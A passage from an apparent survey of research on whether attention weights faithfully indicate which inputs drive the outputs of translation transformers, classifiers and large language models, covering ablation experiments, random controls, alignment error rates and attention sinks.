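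If a word is removed from one head's attention, the other 47 heads can still attend to it. If it is removed from every head in a layer, the other layers can still attend to it. The decoder's state also keeps whatever earlier layers collected about the word, because each layer adds its output to that state through a residual connection. Even removing the word from all 48 heads at one step doesn't cut off all information about it, because the encoder's self-attention has already mixed it into its neighbours' vectors, and the decoder's self-attention can retrieve information about it from earlier output positions.

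The layers also differ in which source words they attend to. In the German-English transformers that Kobayashi and colleagues trained, the early layers attended mostly to the source word for the output word just written, which is the decoder's current input. The later layers attended to the source word for the next output word. When the model has written "a" and is about to write "student", an early layer attends to "ein" and a late one to "Schüler", so averaging attention over all the layers mixes the two.

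Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, added up the cross-attention weights of NLLB-200, a transformer that translates between 200 languages, over all layers, heads and output steps. When it translated from English into four African languages, the end-of-sentence token received 78 to 87% of the total and ordinary words only 9 to 17%. On these figures, the largest weight after averaging over layers and heads would fall on the end-of-sentence token for most output words, so an experiment that removed the largest weight would mostly test the effect of that token.

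### Weights multiplied by vector lengths

Kobayashi and colleagues propose measuring the length of αf(x) instead of α alone. This length is exactly how far a head's output moves when an experimenter zeroes the weight without rescaling the others. For a whole layer, they add the vectors across heads before measuring the length, so contributions in opposite directions cancel.

In BERT, the attention weights and vector lengths offset each other for some tokens. The separator token, which marks the end of a text passage, often received a large weight but had a short vector. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for this token and −0.06 for ordinary words. BERT also gave frequent words shorter vectors, while its attention weights hardly depended on frequency.

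For translation, they tested whether this measure gives better word alignments. They linked each output word to the source word with the largest weight, or the longest weighted vector, and compared the links with human ones by the alignment error rate:

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

A is the set of extracted links, S is the set that annotators marked as certain, and P is the set of certain and possible links together. A score of 0% is perfect. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2021) used the same language pair, training data and test sentences, but ignored the weights on the end-of-sentence token and the final punctuation mark. The table gives error rates in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

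| Method | Links for the word about to be written | Links for the word just written |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, mean of the layers' error rates | 68.4 | 68.5 |
| Attention weights, best layer | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Weighted vector lengths, best layer | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| Attention weights without the final tokens | 39.3 | 23.5 |

The choice of layer matters more than the choice between weights and vector lengths. The two corrections produce similar gains, which suggests that the lengths help mainly by discounting the final tokens. GIZA++, a much older statistical program built for word alignment, scores 21.0.

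These figures don't measure which source words the model used. The best scores in the table come from links to a word the decoder has already written, so they can't explain its next choice. Kobayashi and colleagues also identified the layer whose weighted vectors were longest on average, the one that adds most to the decoder's state. Its error rate was 25.0% for the word just written and 83.0% for the word about to be written. The cross-attention that contributes most therefore points to a source word that the decoder has apparently finished with. It may still affect the next word, but finding out how would require intervening on that layer.

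The error rate can also penalise faithful attention. If a model writes "gentlemen" only because it has just written "ladies and", annotators will still link "gentlemen" to a German noun, and attention that is not on that noun will count as an error.

### Looking away from the source

Ferrando and Costa-jussà argue that many alignment errors have this cause. In the best layer for the word about to be written, about 61% of the errors linked a word to the final tokens. In four of their five trained models, the end-of-sentence token had a value vector of almost zero length, and in the fifth the final punctuation mark did. A head that puts most of its weight on such a token adds almost nothing to the decoder's state, so the next word depends on the translation so far.

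To check this, they added small amounts of random noise to the vectors of either the source words or the words already produced, and measured how much the probability of the next word varied. In the sentence they analyse in detail, "gentlemen" depended heavily on the translation so far, particularly on "ladies" according to the gradients. "By" depended mostly on "begin", and "for" on "thanking". The model put large attention weights on the final tokens when producing all these words. By contrast, the first piece of the rare name "Burtone", which the model writes in three pieces, depended almost entirely on the source.

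Across the test set, 49% of prepositions had more than half their attention on the final tokens, compared with 34% of particles, 24% of nouns, 9% of determiners and 7% of numerals. Particles rank above numerals, as in the recurrent model of Moradi and colleagues. Determiners differ, because that model often still produced them when attention was removed, but here they rarely coincide with attention to the final tokens. Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that function words are more prone to this than content words, yet auxiliaries have the lowest share (4.5%), and nouns have a higher share than conjunctions such as "and". Some nouns may be included because the later pieces of a split word also tend to attend to the final tokens.

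I find the account of the mechanism convincing, since a vector of almost zero length can't add content whatever its weight. I am less convinced by the link to the balance between source and translation. The paper shows noise measurements for only one sentence, and it reports no experiment that changes the attention to the final tokens and measures the effect on the output.

The usual removal procedure would give a misleading result in such an experiment. If the end-of-sentence token has weight α and a vector of zero length, a head's output comes entirely from the other positions. Zeroing α and rescaling the other weights divides that output by 1 − α, so with α at 0.8 the output becomes five times as long. The next word might well change, but only because of this increase, since the removed token contributed nothing to the output. Without rescaling, the removal would change nothing. Serrano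 and Smith had good reason to rescale for recurrent classifiers, but for a token of this kind, an experimenter should report results with and without rescaling.

### Learning which weights matter

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Calibration for Transformer in Neural Machine Translation*, avoid choosing a head or layer in advance. They train a small additional network that produces a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for every source position, separately in each of the 48 heads and at each output step. The mask changes the attention weights a to

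aᵖ = m·a + (1 − m)·(1/n)

where n is the number of source positions. A mask value of 1 leaves a weight alone and a value of 0 replaces it with the uniform weight. The network minimises

−L(aᵖ) + β‖1 − m‖²

where L(aᵖ) is the translation loss under the changed weights. The first term rewards masks that damage the translation, and the second charges for every weight they change. Low mask values should therefore mark the positions where the attention matters most.

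The formula moves attention weights toward uniform instead of removing them, although Lu and colleagues describe this as finding the inputs whose removal hurts. In a 20-word sentence, the uniform weight is 0.05. A mask value of 0 cuts a weight of 0.6 to 0.05, which is close to a removal, but it also raises a weight of 0.001 to 0.05. A low mask value can therefore mean either that the model needs to attend to a word or that it needs to ignore it. The masks are also not very selective. Over the values of β that Lu and colleagues tried, the average mask was roughly 0.3 to 0.45, so a typical weight moved more than halfway to uniform.

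Lu and colleagues compare the masks with attention indirectly, by comparing each with the gradient of the output word's probability with respect to each encoder vector. In their Chinese-English model, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was about 0.17 in every layer, while the correlation between masks and gradients was about 0.22. This means that attention and gradients put 58 to 59% of source-word pairs in the same order, and masks and gradients about 61%. The masks are only slightly closer to the gradients, and Lu and colleagues do not report how often the most attended word also has the lowest mask value.

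*Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance* (2019) compares the rankings more directly by replacing the highest-ranked source words in a Chinese-English transformer with zero vectors. Replacing the words ranked highest by gradients damaged the translation more than replacing those ranked highest by last-layer attention. This is evidence about how well attention in one layer identifies the important words in a sentence, but not about how well it explains the choice of any single output word.

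Lu and colleagues use the masks to correct the attention. They multiply each weight by e^(1−m), so weights with a low mask value m grow by a factor of up to 2.7, and mix the result with the original weights. Setting the mixture with a learned gate worked best on most language pairs. It raised BLEU by 0.58 to 0.84 on four Chinese-English test sets, by 0.38 from English to German, and by 1.44 from English to Romanian, the pair with the least training data. A version that phased in the correction during training did better from English to German, gaining 0.73. The corrections were largest where the original attention was most spread out, partly because multiplying by at most 2.7 can't change a distribution much if one position already holds nearly all the weight.

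The higher BLEU shows that the extra network helps translation, but not that the original weights misrepresented the original model. In one example, the uncorrected model is translating a Chinese sentence about heavy snow. After writing "deaths", it puts most of its attention on the end-of-sentence token and stops, leaving out the part about traffic. The corrected model attends to "traffic" and "interruption" and translates them. Lu and colleagues call the uncorrected model's attention wrong. It was wrong for translating the sentence, but it may have accurately explained why the model stopped, since a decoder that receives almost no information from the source has little to translate. The example is also some evidence against Moradi and colleagues' advice that engineers should not consult attention when a translation ends too early.

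The mask network adds about 6 million parameters and trains together with the translation model. Lu and colleagues don't include a control that keeps these parameters but removes the reward for damaging the translation, so it's unclear how much of the gain depends on finding important inputs.

### Removing heads

The first removal experiments on translation transformers removed whole heads, not the weights on particular words. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) pruned 38 of the 48 encoder heads of an English-Russian model, which lowered its BLEU score by only 0.15. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) found that translation depended much more on cross-attention than on self-attention. Pruning more than 60% of the cross-attention heads ruined the translations, but the model still scored about 30 BLEU when either the encoder or the decoder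 kept only a fifth of its self-attention heads. Vashishth and colleagues similarly found that shuffling cross-attention did some of the worst damage.

Large language models also depend on a small number of heads when they translate. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, studied 20 translation directions in several model families and found that 5 to 10 heads, less than 1% of the total, mattered far more than the rest. One group of heads carries the identity of the target language, and a mostly different group carries the meaning of the source sentence. Zeroing the outputs of the selected heads damaged translation significantly more than zeroing the same number of random heads. Without the heads that carry the target language's identity, the models could no longer answer in the right language.

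These heads need not be specialised for translation. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026), replacing the outputs of the ten most important heads for a target language with their averages harmed translation, but also answers to multiple-choice questions and judgements of whether sentences in one language were acceptable. Removing a head removes its attention to every word, so none of these results directly tests whether the head's largest weight falls on the word that mattered.

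### One head and one word

Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, changed the weight that a single attention head gave to a single word. They set it to 0.01 or 0.99, and the softmax divided the rest among the other words in the original proportions. Setting it to 0.01 is almost the same as zeroing the weight and rescaling the others. The task was to translate the English "it" into the right German pronoun, which depends on the gender of the noun that "it" refers to, often in an earlier sentence.

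In a small English-German transformer, six cross-attention heads stood out for their attention to the English pronoun while the model was choosing the German one. Changing this attention weight affected accuracy in only two of the six. The strongest effects were in the decoder's self-attention, where reducing one head's attention to the German noun lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points and increasing it raised accuracy by more than 5.

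The unresponsive heads are weaker evidence against attention than they seem. The candidate answers are all translations of "it", and "it" doesn't indicate the gender of a German noun. A head could be essential for producing a pronoun at all and still not affect the result of this test. Mąka and colleagues likewise suggest that such heads serve other purposes.

Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, extended the method to four language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They separate three properties that a heat map does not distinguish: whether a head attends to a word, whether the model needs that attention (accuracy falls when the weight is set to 0.01), and whether more of it helps (accuracy rises at 0.99). In EuroLLM 1.7B, they took two heads with high average attention to a relevant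 word and varied the weight in steps from 0.01 to 0.99. Neither lowering nor raising it changed accuracy significantly. They suspect the heads are redundant, because other heads attend to the same words. Reducing the weight in all those heads at once would test this, as removing several sentences at once did for document classifiers.

### Blocking the source sentence in language models

A large language model usually has no separate cross-attention. Each head has one set of weights covering the instructions, the source sentence and the translation so far, so the largest weight may not be on a source word. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) describes some heads that attend mainly to source words, others that attend to language names and colons, and others that attend to neighbouring tokens. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026), a system for simultaneous translation, selects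 the eight heads of a Gemma model that best match word alignments, but even these heads put 81% of their attention on parts of the prompt outside the source sentence.

Researchers have therefore blocked attention to whole stretches of text. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, gave four models a few example translations and blocked attention to parts of the prompt from a chosen layer upwards. A 32-layer Llama model translating from French into English no longer needed to attend to the examples after about layer 14. When Sia and colleagues also blocked the source sentence, the models needed access to the blocked text until much later layers, and two of the model types stayed below their normal quality however late the blocking began. By the middle layers, the models seem to have encoded that the task is translation, but they still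 use the source sentence in later layers.

*How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent experiment. It used four English-French models, each with 1.3 billion parameters and 24 layers. Three had seen documents joined to their translations for at least part of their training, while the fourth had seen the same documents and translations sampled separately. The input was eight sentences in one language followed by their translation in the other. Huang and colleagues kept the translation fixed and measured the loss on its sentences 4 to 8, first normally and then while blocking attention from those sentences to source sentences 4 to 8 in layers 9 to 16. In place of a random-weight control, they did the same with an unrelated source text and subtracted the result.

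With French as the target, blocking raised the adjusted loss by 0.40 nats per token in the separately trained model and by 0.62 to 0.73 in the others. With English as the target, it raised the loss by 0.54 in the separately trained model and by 0.87 to 0.95 in the others. A rise of 0.40 nats means the correct token's probability falls to about 67% of its former value on (geometric) average, and a rise of 0.95 means it falls to about 39%. Adding source sentences 4 to 8 to an input with only the first three lowered the adjusted loss by 0.72 to 1.32 nats, so blocking a third of the layers cancels roughly half or more of the benefit of having the source sentences.

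The true dependence is probably larger, because the other 16 layers could still attend to the blocked sentences. So could the first three sentences of the translation, which might then pass the information on. Information from the blocked sentences can't have reached the earlier source sentences, because these models attend only to earlier text.

Huang and colleagues also used a finer measure than counting changed words, because they measured probabilities. But they blocked five sentences at once, in every head of eight layers. To test whether the largest weight marks the source word that matters most, an experimenter would have to block one word at a time and compare the effect of blocking the most attended word with that of blocking a random word from the same sentence.

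## Transformer classifiers: direction of the effect and random controls

Removing an input can raise a classifier's confidence in its prediction as well as lower it, as position 3 in the worked example showed. A count of decision flips misses such changes. It also doesn't measure how much the output would have changed if the experimenter had removed something else of the same size. Vashishth and colleagues had found that BERT performs much worse with shuffled attention weights, but a drop in performance doesn't show whether the most attended word supported or opposed the prediction. Later studies, many of them on transformers, measured the direction of the effect and compared its size with that of random removals.

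### When removing the most attended input raises confidence

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, require two things of a faithful explanation. Inputs with larger scores should have larger effects, and the sign of each score should match the direction of the effect. Their violation test checks the signs. It takes the input x* with the largest score in absolute value, removes it, and measures the change in the probability of the predicted class ŷ:

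ΔC = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without x*)

An explanation fails if ΔC and the score of x* have opposite signs. Attention weights are never negative, so attention fails whenever removing the most attended input makes the model more confident. The violation rate is the share of examples on which an explanation fails.

The experiments cover nine datasets and six tasks, from sentiment classification to questions about images, where the model's answer comes from a fixed list. Liu and colleagues test recurrent and convolutional classifiers on the text tasks. They test the two transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, and two older attention models only on the questions about images. They remove inputs by deleting them, setting their attention weights to zero, or replacing them with a mask token (for an image region, a vector of zeros), and average the results across the three methods.

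In one experiment on BUTD, one of the older models, removing the 10% of image regions with the most attention in many cases made the model more confident of its original answer, such as "donut". This happened even for images where the attention weights ranked the regions well by the size of their effect. An attention heat map can therefore pick out the influential regions and still mislead a reader who takes them as reasons for the answer.

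The table gives average violation rates in per cent. Rows that combine attention with a gradient use the gradient with respect to the attention weights.

| Score | Recurrent, convolutional and older image models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| Attention | 30.9 | 45.4 |
| Attention times vector length | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| Attention times gradient (last layer in transformers) | 6.9 | 28.7 |
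| Attention times gradient, all layers | – | 21.2 |
| Input times gradient | 12.1 | 50.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5 | 41.9 |

In the transformers, attention fails the violation test almost as often as random scores do, but the weights still contain some information about which inputs matter. When Liu and colleagues removed the top 5, 10, 20 and 50% of inputs, the transformers' confidence fell by an average of 0.136 with inputs ranked by attention and 0.028 with inputs ranked randomly. The violation test is based on a single input and counts a tiny rise in confidence the same as a large one, so some failures may come from inputs whose removal hardly mattered.

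The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the transformers were tested only on image questions. Attention also failed about 40% of the time in BUTD, so the task probably explains part of the gap. Depth may explain some of the rest, since the violation rate rose for almost every method when Liu and colleagues added layers to their recurrent and convolutional classifiers for SST and Yelp.

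### Weak support, opposition and the sign of the gradient

Confidence can rise even when the removed input supported the prediction. By the removal formula, a simple two-class model with rescaling becomes more confident whenever the removed position's own margin mᵢ is below the overall margin M (both measured in favour of the predicted class), even if mᵢ is positive. For example, a mildly favourable sentence in a glowing review supports the positive rating less strongly than the other sentences do, so the model is more confident without it.

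The differences M − mᵢ, weighted by attention, add up to zero, so unless all the margins are equal, every text contains some positions whose removal raises confidence and some whose removal lowers it. A violation rate of 40 to 50% for random scores is therefore unsurprising and doesn't mean that nearly half of all inputs oppose the prediction. Zeroing a weight without rescaling avoids this ambiguity, because the margin then changes by −αᵢmᵢ, which is positive only if the position is evidence for the other class.

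Multiplying attention by the gradient greatly reduces violations, and Liu and colleagues emphasise the gradient's sign as the reason. For example, one Yelp review praises "good service" but complains of "horrible garbage". The model predicts a negative rating, but attention can only give both phrases positive scores. Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by using only the sign of the gradient g, then only its absolute value. The rates are again in per cent.

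| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| α · sign(g) | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| α · \|g\| | 15 | 7 | 25 |
| α · g | 2 | 3 | 6 |

In a model with one set of attention weights, α and α · sign(g) select the same input and differ only in the sign they give it, as do α · |g| and α · g. On AG News, adding signs to the most attended input lowers the violation rate from 28% to 18%, while selecting a different input without adding signs lowers it to 7%. On the other two datasets, the two changes help about equally. Selecting the wrong input therefore contributes at least as much to attention's failures as lacking a sign.

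*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) reports that a system for detecting fake speech attended to a harmful input. In one of two test settings, the model consistently attended to its branch for biophonetic cues, yet removing that branch lowered the error. The correlation between attention and causal contribution was −0.28 in that setting (p = 0.35) and 0.62 in the other. The heat maps were numerically stable in both settings, so stability is not evidence of faithfulness.

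### Comparing with random removals of the same size

Serrano and Smith compared the largest weight with a single random one. A random control matters even more when the experimenter removes a large part of the input, because almost any large removal damages a prediction. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, give an example in which a vision transformer lost more than 0.9 of its confidence after they removed the top 30% of an image's pixels, whether the pixels were ranked by attention, by a more elaborate method or at random. Across whole datasets, random scores sometimes did better than established methods on common metrics that remove pixels cumulatively.

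Wu and colleagues instead divide the pixels into ten groups by score and replace one group at a time with the image's average value. For each pair of groups, they add the difference in score if the higher-scoring group causes the larger drop in confidence, and subtract it otherwise. They then divide the total by the sum of the absolute differences to get a coefficient between −1 and 1, with an expected value of 0 for random scores.

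Last-layer attention scored 0.18 on ImageNet, averaged over three vision transformers. Combining attention from all layers raised the score to 0.25, adding gradients to last-layer attention raised it to 0.38, and doing both raised it to 0.46. Last-layer attention separated broad regions better than fine ones, scoring 0.32 with five groups of pixels and 0.14 with twenty.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, use a random control for language models. They keep the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and either delete the others or replace them with tokens from other examples. They then calculate how much of the prediction survives:

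retention = (s(kept) − s(empty)) / (s(full) − s(empty))

Here s is the model's score for its prediction given the kept tokens, an empty text or the full text. In Basu and Chakraborty's illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive sentiment, 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, and 0.50 for an empty text, so retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. They repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of these sets that the selected tokens beat. The test therefore measures whether the attended tokens are enough for the prediction, not whether the model needs them.

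Transformers also have no single attention ranking, so Madsen and colleagues left RoBERTa's attention out of their comparison with random masking. Basu and Chakraborty average the weights over all layers and heads, so attention sinks may occupy some of the top 20%. The table gives the win rates for attention as percentages, with deletion first and replacement second. E-SNLI is a version of SNLI in which annotators marked the words that justify each answer.

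| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 61 / 52 | 44 / 38 | 64 / 68 | 71 / 73 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45 / 46 | 50 / 49 | 67 / 66 | 57 / 51 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53 / 53 | 71 / 92 | 86 / 43 | 56 / 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53 / 52 | 53 / 75 | 85 / 74 | 48 / 49 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68 / 60 | 95 / 96 | 77 / 78 | 62 / 60 |
| Mistral 7B | 58 / 56 | 84 / 90 | 71 / 68 | 52 / 43 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62 / 54 | 85 / 81 | 64 / 66 | 49 / 47 |

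Attention usually does better than random, but often only slightly, especially on the short sentences of SST-2 and on AG News. Basu and Chakraborty call a win rate above 60% faithful. This standard is lenient, because at 60%, four in ten random sets do at least as well as the attended tokens.

Gradients did worse than attention in 25 of the 28 comparisons under deletion. In 14 of the 28, they lost to random tokens more often than they won, while attention did so in only 4. In some SST-2 reviews, gradients ranked the opening "a" highest and the adjectives low. On e-SNLI with Llama 3.1, however, gradients had the highest win rate of all, 97%. Input times gradient also did badly in Liu and colleagues' transformers. Gradients seem to be most useful in transformers when combined with attention.

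On e-SNLI, Basu and Chakraborty also measured how much the selected tokens overlapped with the words annotators had marked. In the three models they checked, this overlap was almost uncorrelated with the win rate (correlations below 0.04 in absolute value). This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that agreement with people is not evidence of faithfulness.

In BERT, attention beat the random sets by a statistically significant margin on 33% of IMDB reviews and on 0% of the examples in four other datasets. The zeros are weaker evidence against attention than they look, because attention could have beaten every random set on nearly a tenth of a dataset's examples and still scored 0%. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, so after the correction for testing hundreds of examples at once, the share of significant examples can only be 0% or at least about 10%.

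### Deleting, replacing and masking

Basu and Chakraborty treat a win rate of 55% as the threshold for positive evidence. Attention's win rate crossed this threshold in 5 of the 28 cases when they switched from deletion to replacement. The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where it fell from 86% to 43%. The win rate for gradients stayed at about 83% for the same model and task, so the replaced texts were still usable as a test.

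Deletion distorts the input by reducing a long review to fragments, which may be why four of the seven models had higher win rates with replacement on IMDB. Replacement preserves the length, but the new tokens may be evidence for another class. Basu and Chakraborty exclude obvious label words from the replacements to limit this.

In GPT-2 on SST-2, attention's win rate fell from 60% with deletion to 13% with masking. Basu and Chakraborty don't use masking for their main results on generative models because it produces degenerate outputs. However, the random sets undergo the same masking, so unless many scores are tied, meaningless outputs should push the win rate towards 50%. A rate of 13% suggests a systematic effect that they don't explain. Attention's win rate in GPT-2 also varied with the wording of the instruction, from 43% to 73% across five versions of the SST-2 prompt.

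They recommend treating a difference between the deletion and replacement results as a sign of uncertainty, and agreement as strong evidence. Reporting both is sensible, but agreement is limited evidence here because both methods keep the attended tokens, so neither shows how the model behaves without them.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) tests both keeping and removing words. It starts from an earlier metric that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, so methods with higher average scores keep more words. On IMDB, random scores kept 80 words on average and last-layer attention kept 17, and the random scores scored better on the keeping test (0.132 against 0.052). To correct this, Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power that gives every method the same expected share of words,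 then repeat the tests for shares from 5% to 95%.

After the correction, attention beat random scores on the keeping test in both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, averaged over five datasets. On the removal test the two were nearly level, at 0.768 for attention against 0.779 for random scores in one model and 0.507 against 0.499 in the other. Attention was ahead in 7 of the 10 combinations of model and dataset, but on SST-2 removing attended words changed the output less than removing random ones in both models. Huang and Chan note that explanation methods beat random scores only at shares above about half. This weakly supports treating the few most attended words as the decisive ones.

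### Lessons from removing whole heads

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, removes whole attention heads from GPT-2 small, not the weights on single words. The experiment therefore can't show whether a head's largest weight marks the right word, but it does show how easily a removal can go wrong in a transformer. Each layer has 12 heads, and an output projection combines their outputs z₁ to z₁₂:

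y = W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + … + W₁₂z₁₂

An experimenter can remove head h's term, W_h z_h, by setting z_h to zero before the projection. Huang found existing code that instead zeroed a block of numbers in y, after the projection had mixed the heads. This deletes part of every head's contribution and leaves most of head h's in place.

Huang compared the two procedures on a copying task, in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the measured effects correlated at only 0.057, and the procedures shared none of their five most important heads. In the smaller DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001, again with no overlap. An experimenter who zeroes single attention weights could make a similar mistake, because the weight has to change before the head sums its weighted vectors.

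Accuracy can also miss the effect of a correct removal. GPT-2 got 0% on a set of addition problems, so no removal could lower its score. On the copying task it got 99.5%, but the average log-probability of the right word was −0.83, equivalent to a probability of about 0.44. Huang therefore measured log-probability, which can change even when the model's first choice doesn't.

To avoid choosing heads that looked important by chance, Huang selected the top five on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average for random sets of five heads was 0.029, and some sets had a negative average, so removing one of their heads made the right word more probable on average. Four of the five selected heads were in the first two layers,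 where removing any head might be unusually disruptive, so Huang also drew random heads from the same layers. Their average was 0.051, and none of the 1,000 random sets reached the selected heads' average.

The selected heads clearly matter to GPT-2's output, but they may not be specific to copying, because removing them also lowered the log-probability of correct answers to the addition problems. The effect on copying was larger by 0.139, but this gap was not clearly larger than the gap for random heads (p = 0.078). In a larger repeat, it shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The same comparison showed an effect specific to copying in DistilGPT2 (p = 0.001). Huang adds that part of any effect may arise because zeroing a head gives the later layers unfamiliar input.

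## Large language models: high attention with little contribution

In a large language model, the largest attention weight very often falls on the first token of the input, whatever that token is. Removing that weight can ruin the output, even though the token holds almost no information about the text. In recurrent classifiers and translation models, a large effect from removing a weight was reasonable evidence that the model had used the content at that position, but this inference fails for the first token in a large language model.

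### Why the first token draws so much attention

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named these positions attention sinks. They wanted to run language models on endless text, such as a day-long conversation, without storing the keys and values of every earlier token. The obvious method, keeping only the most recent keys and values, failed as soon as the first few tokens dropped out of storage. Keeping four of those first tokens fixed the problem. The table gives the perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

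| Model | First four tokens kept | First four tokens dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 5.40 | 5,158 |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.59 | 3,360 |
| MPT-7B | 14.99 | 460 |
| Pythia-12B | 12.09 | 21.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 12.12 | 17.9 |

The test text for Llama-2-13B was a book of 65,000 tokens, so the opening words could hardly have mattered for most of the predictions. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, the perplexity was 5.60, almost as good as with the original words. Some tokens had to be present in those positions, but it made little difference which ones. The damage from removing them varied widely between models and was mild in Falcon and Pythia.

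Xiao and colleagues attribute attention sinks to the softmax. A head's weights must sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, so the head has to put the excess weight on some token. The first tokens receive it because nearly every position in the sequence can attend to them.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, explain why this is useful. They describe a head in Gemma 7B that acts only when the preceding token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the marker that opens every input, whose value vector is very short, so the sink effectively turns the head off by making it add almost nothing. They argue that models need this because every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and with many layers and long texts the tokens' representations would become too alike. When they changed a single word in a prompt (for example "greatest"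 to "best"), the change spread much further through Gemma's representations without the opening marker than with it.

If this is right, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give the first token an average weight of at least 0.8 rises from 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters to 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion. Barbero and colleagues also trained small models on stretches of text of different lengths. Those trained on 128 tokens at a time formed almost no sinks, but sinks did form in those trained on longer stretches.

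Ran-Milo (2026) proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that softmax models need attention sinks for some tasks. In one such task, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. It can't shrink the value vectors of ordinary tokens to zero, because it needs them at the trigger. A one-layer model can therefore output zero only by putting nearly all its attention weight on the opening marker. In a model with several layers, at least one layer must do this at some position. If the weights don't have to sum to 1, a model can solve the task without a sink.

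The first token becomes the sink because each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. The first token therefore attends only to itself, while later tokens average many value vectors and become less distinctive. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that a few units in an early layer of Llama-2-7B amplify the first token's unusual vector until later layers attend to it heavily. When they prevented the token at position 10 from attending to anything before it, it also became a sink. Exaggerating its deviation from the average vector had the same effect, but lengthening its vector alone did not. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise traced the sink to a circuit of two blocks that does not depend on meaningful content.

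Ordinary language modelling doesn't seem to require attention sinks. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) suppressed them by changing the architecture and training, without making the models worse. It is less clear whether sinks help or hinder training. Li and colleagues trained models faster with a change that suppresses sinks, while Peng and colleagues improved training with changes that make sinks form earlier.

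*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a rival view, in which the model stores information at the sink and retrieves it later. This can't be true of the first token, which never receives information from the rest of the text, but it could be true of sinks at other positions. In models that process both images and text, sinks also form on image patches, and *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis in which the sink encodes global information that shapes the output.

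### What removing a sink measures

Barbero and colleagues also trained small models with the opening marker always in first place. Running such a model without the marker raised its loss from 2.69 to 7.56 nats per token (a rise in perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900). Yet the marker's vectors carry no information about the text, because the marker is the same in every text and attends only to itself. A model trained without a fixed marker had nearly the same loss when the marker was absent (2.70 against 2.69), because whichever token came first became the sink.

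Serrano and Smith's tests would rank that marker as the most important input in every document. The random-weight control wouldn't expose the mistake, since removing a random token does far less damage. The line-break experiment is a better control because it keeps the position and changes only the content. If replacing the word preserves the output but removing it doesn't, the model needed the position but didn't use the word.

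Part of the damage comes from rescaling the remaining weights. This stretches a head's output if the removed token had a large weight and a very short value vector, as the end-of-sentence token does in translation. In a language model, this can happen in hundreds of heads at once. Leaving the remaining weights unchanged avoids the stretching, but an experiment by Cunningham and Muça Cirone shows that removing a sink can still do harm.

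### Contribution weights

Cunningham and Muça Cirone measure how much of a layer's output each token accounts for. Let α be the attention weight, v the value vector after the head's output projection, and o the layer's output. The contribution weight is

c = α · (‖v‖ / ‖o‖) · cos(o, v)

The second factor is the length of the value vector relative to the output, which earlier norm-based measures also include. The third factor, which is new, is positive if the vector points the same way as the output, negative if it points the opposite way, and zero if the two are at right angles. The contributions sum to 1 over all positions and heads of a layer, but individual contributions can be negative.

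Suppose a layer has one head, which gives a weight of 0.7 to the first token and weights of 0.2 and 0.1 to two words, and their value vectors are (−0.2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −2). The output is then (0.46, 0), and the contributions are −0.30, 0.87 and 0.43. The first token gets most of the attention but slightly reduces the output. Removing it lengthens the output from 0.46 to 0.60 without rescaling the remaining weights, and to 2.0 with rescaling.

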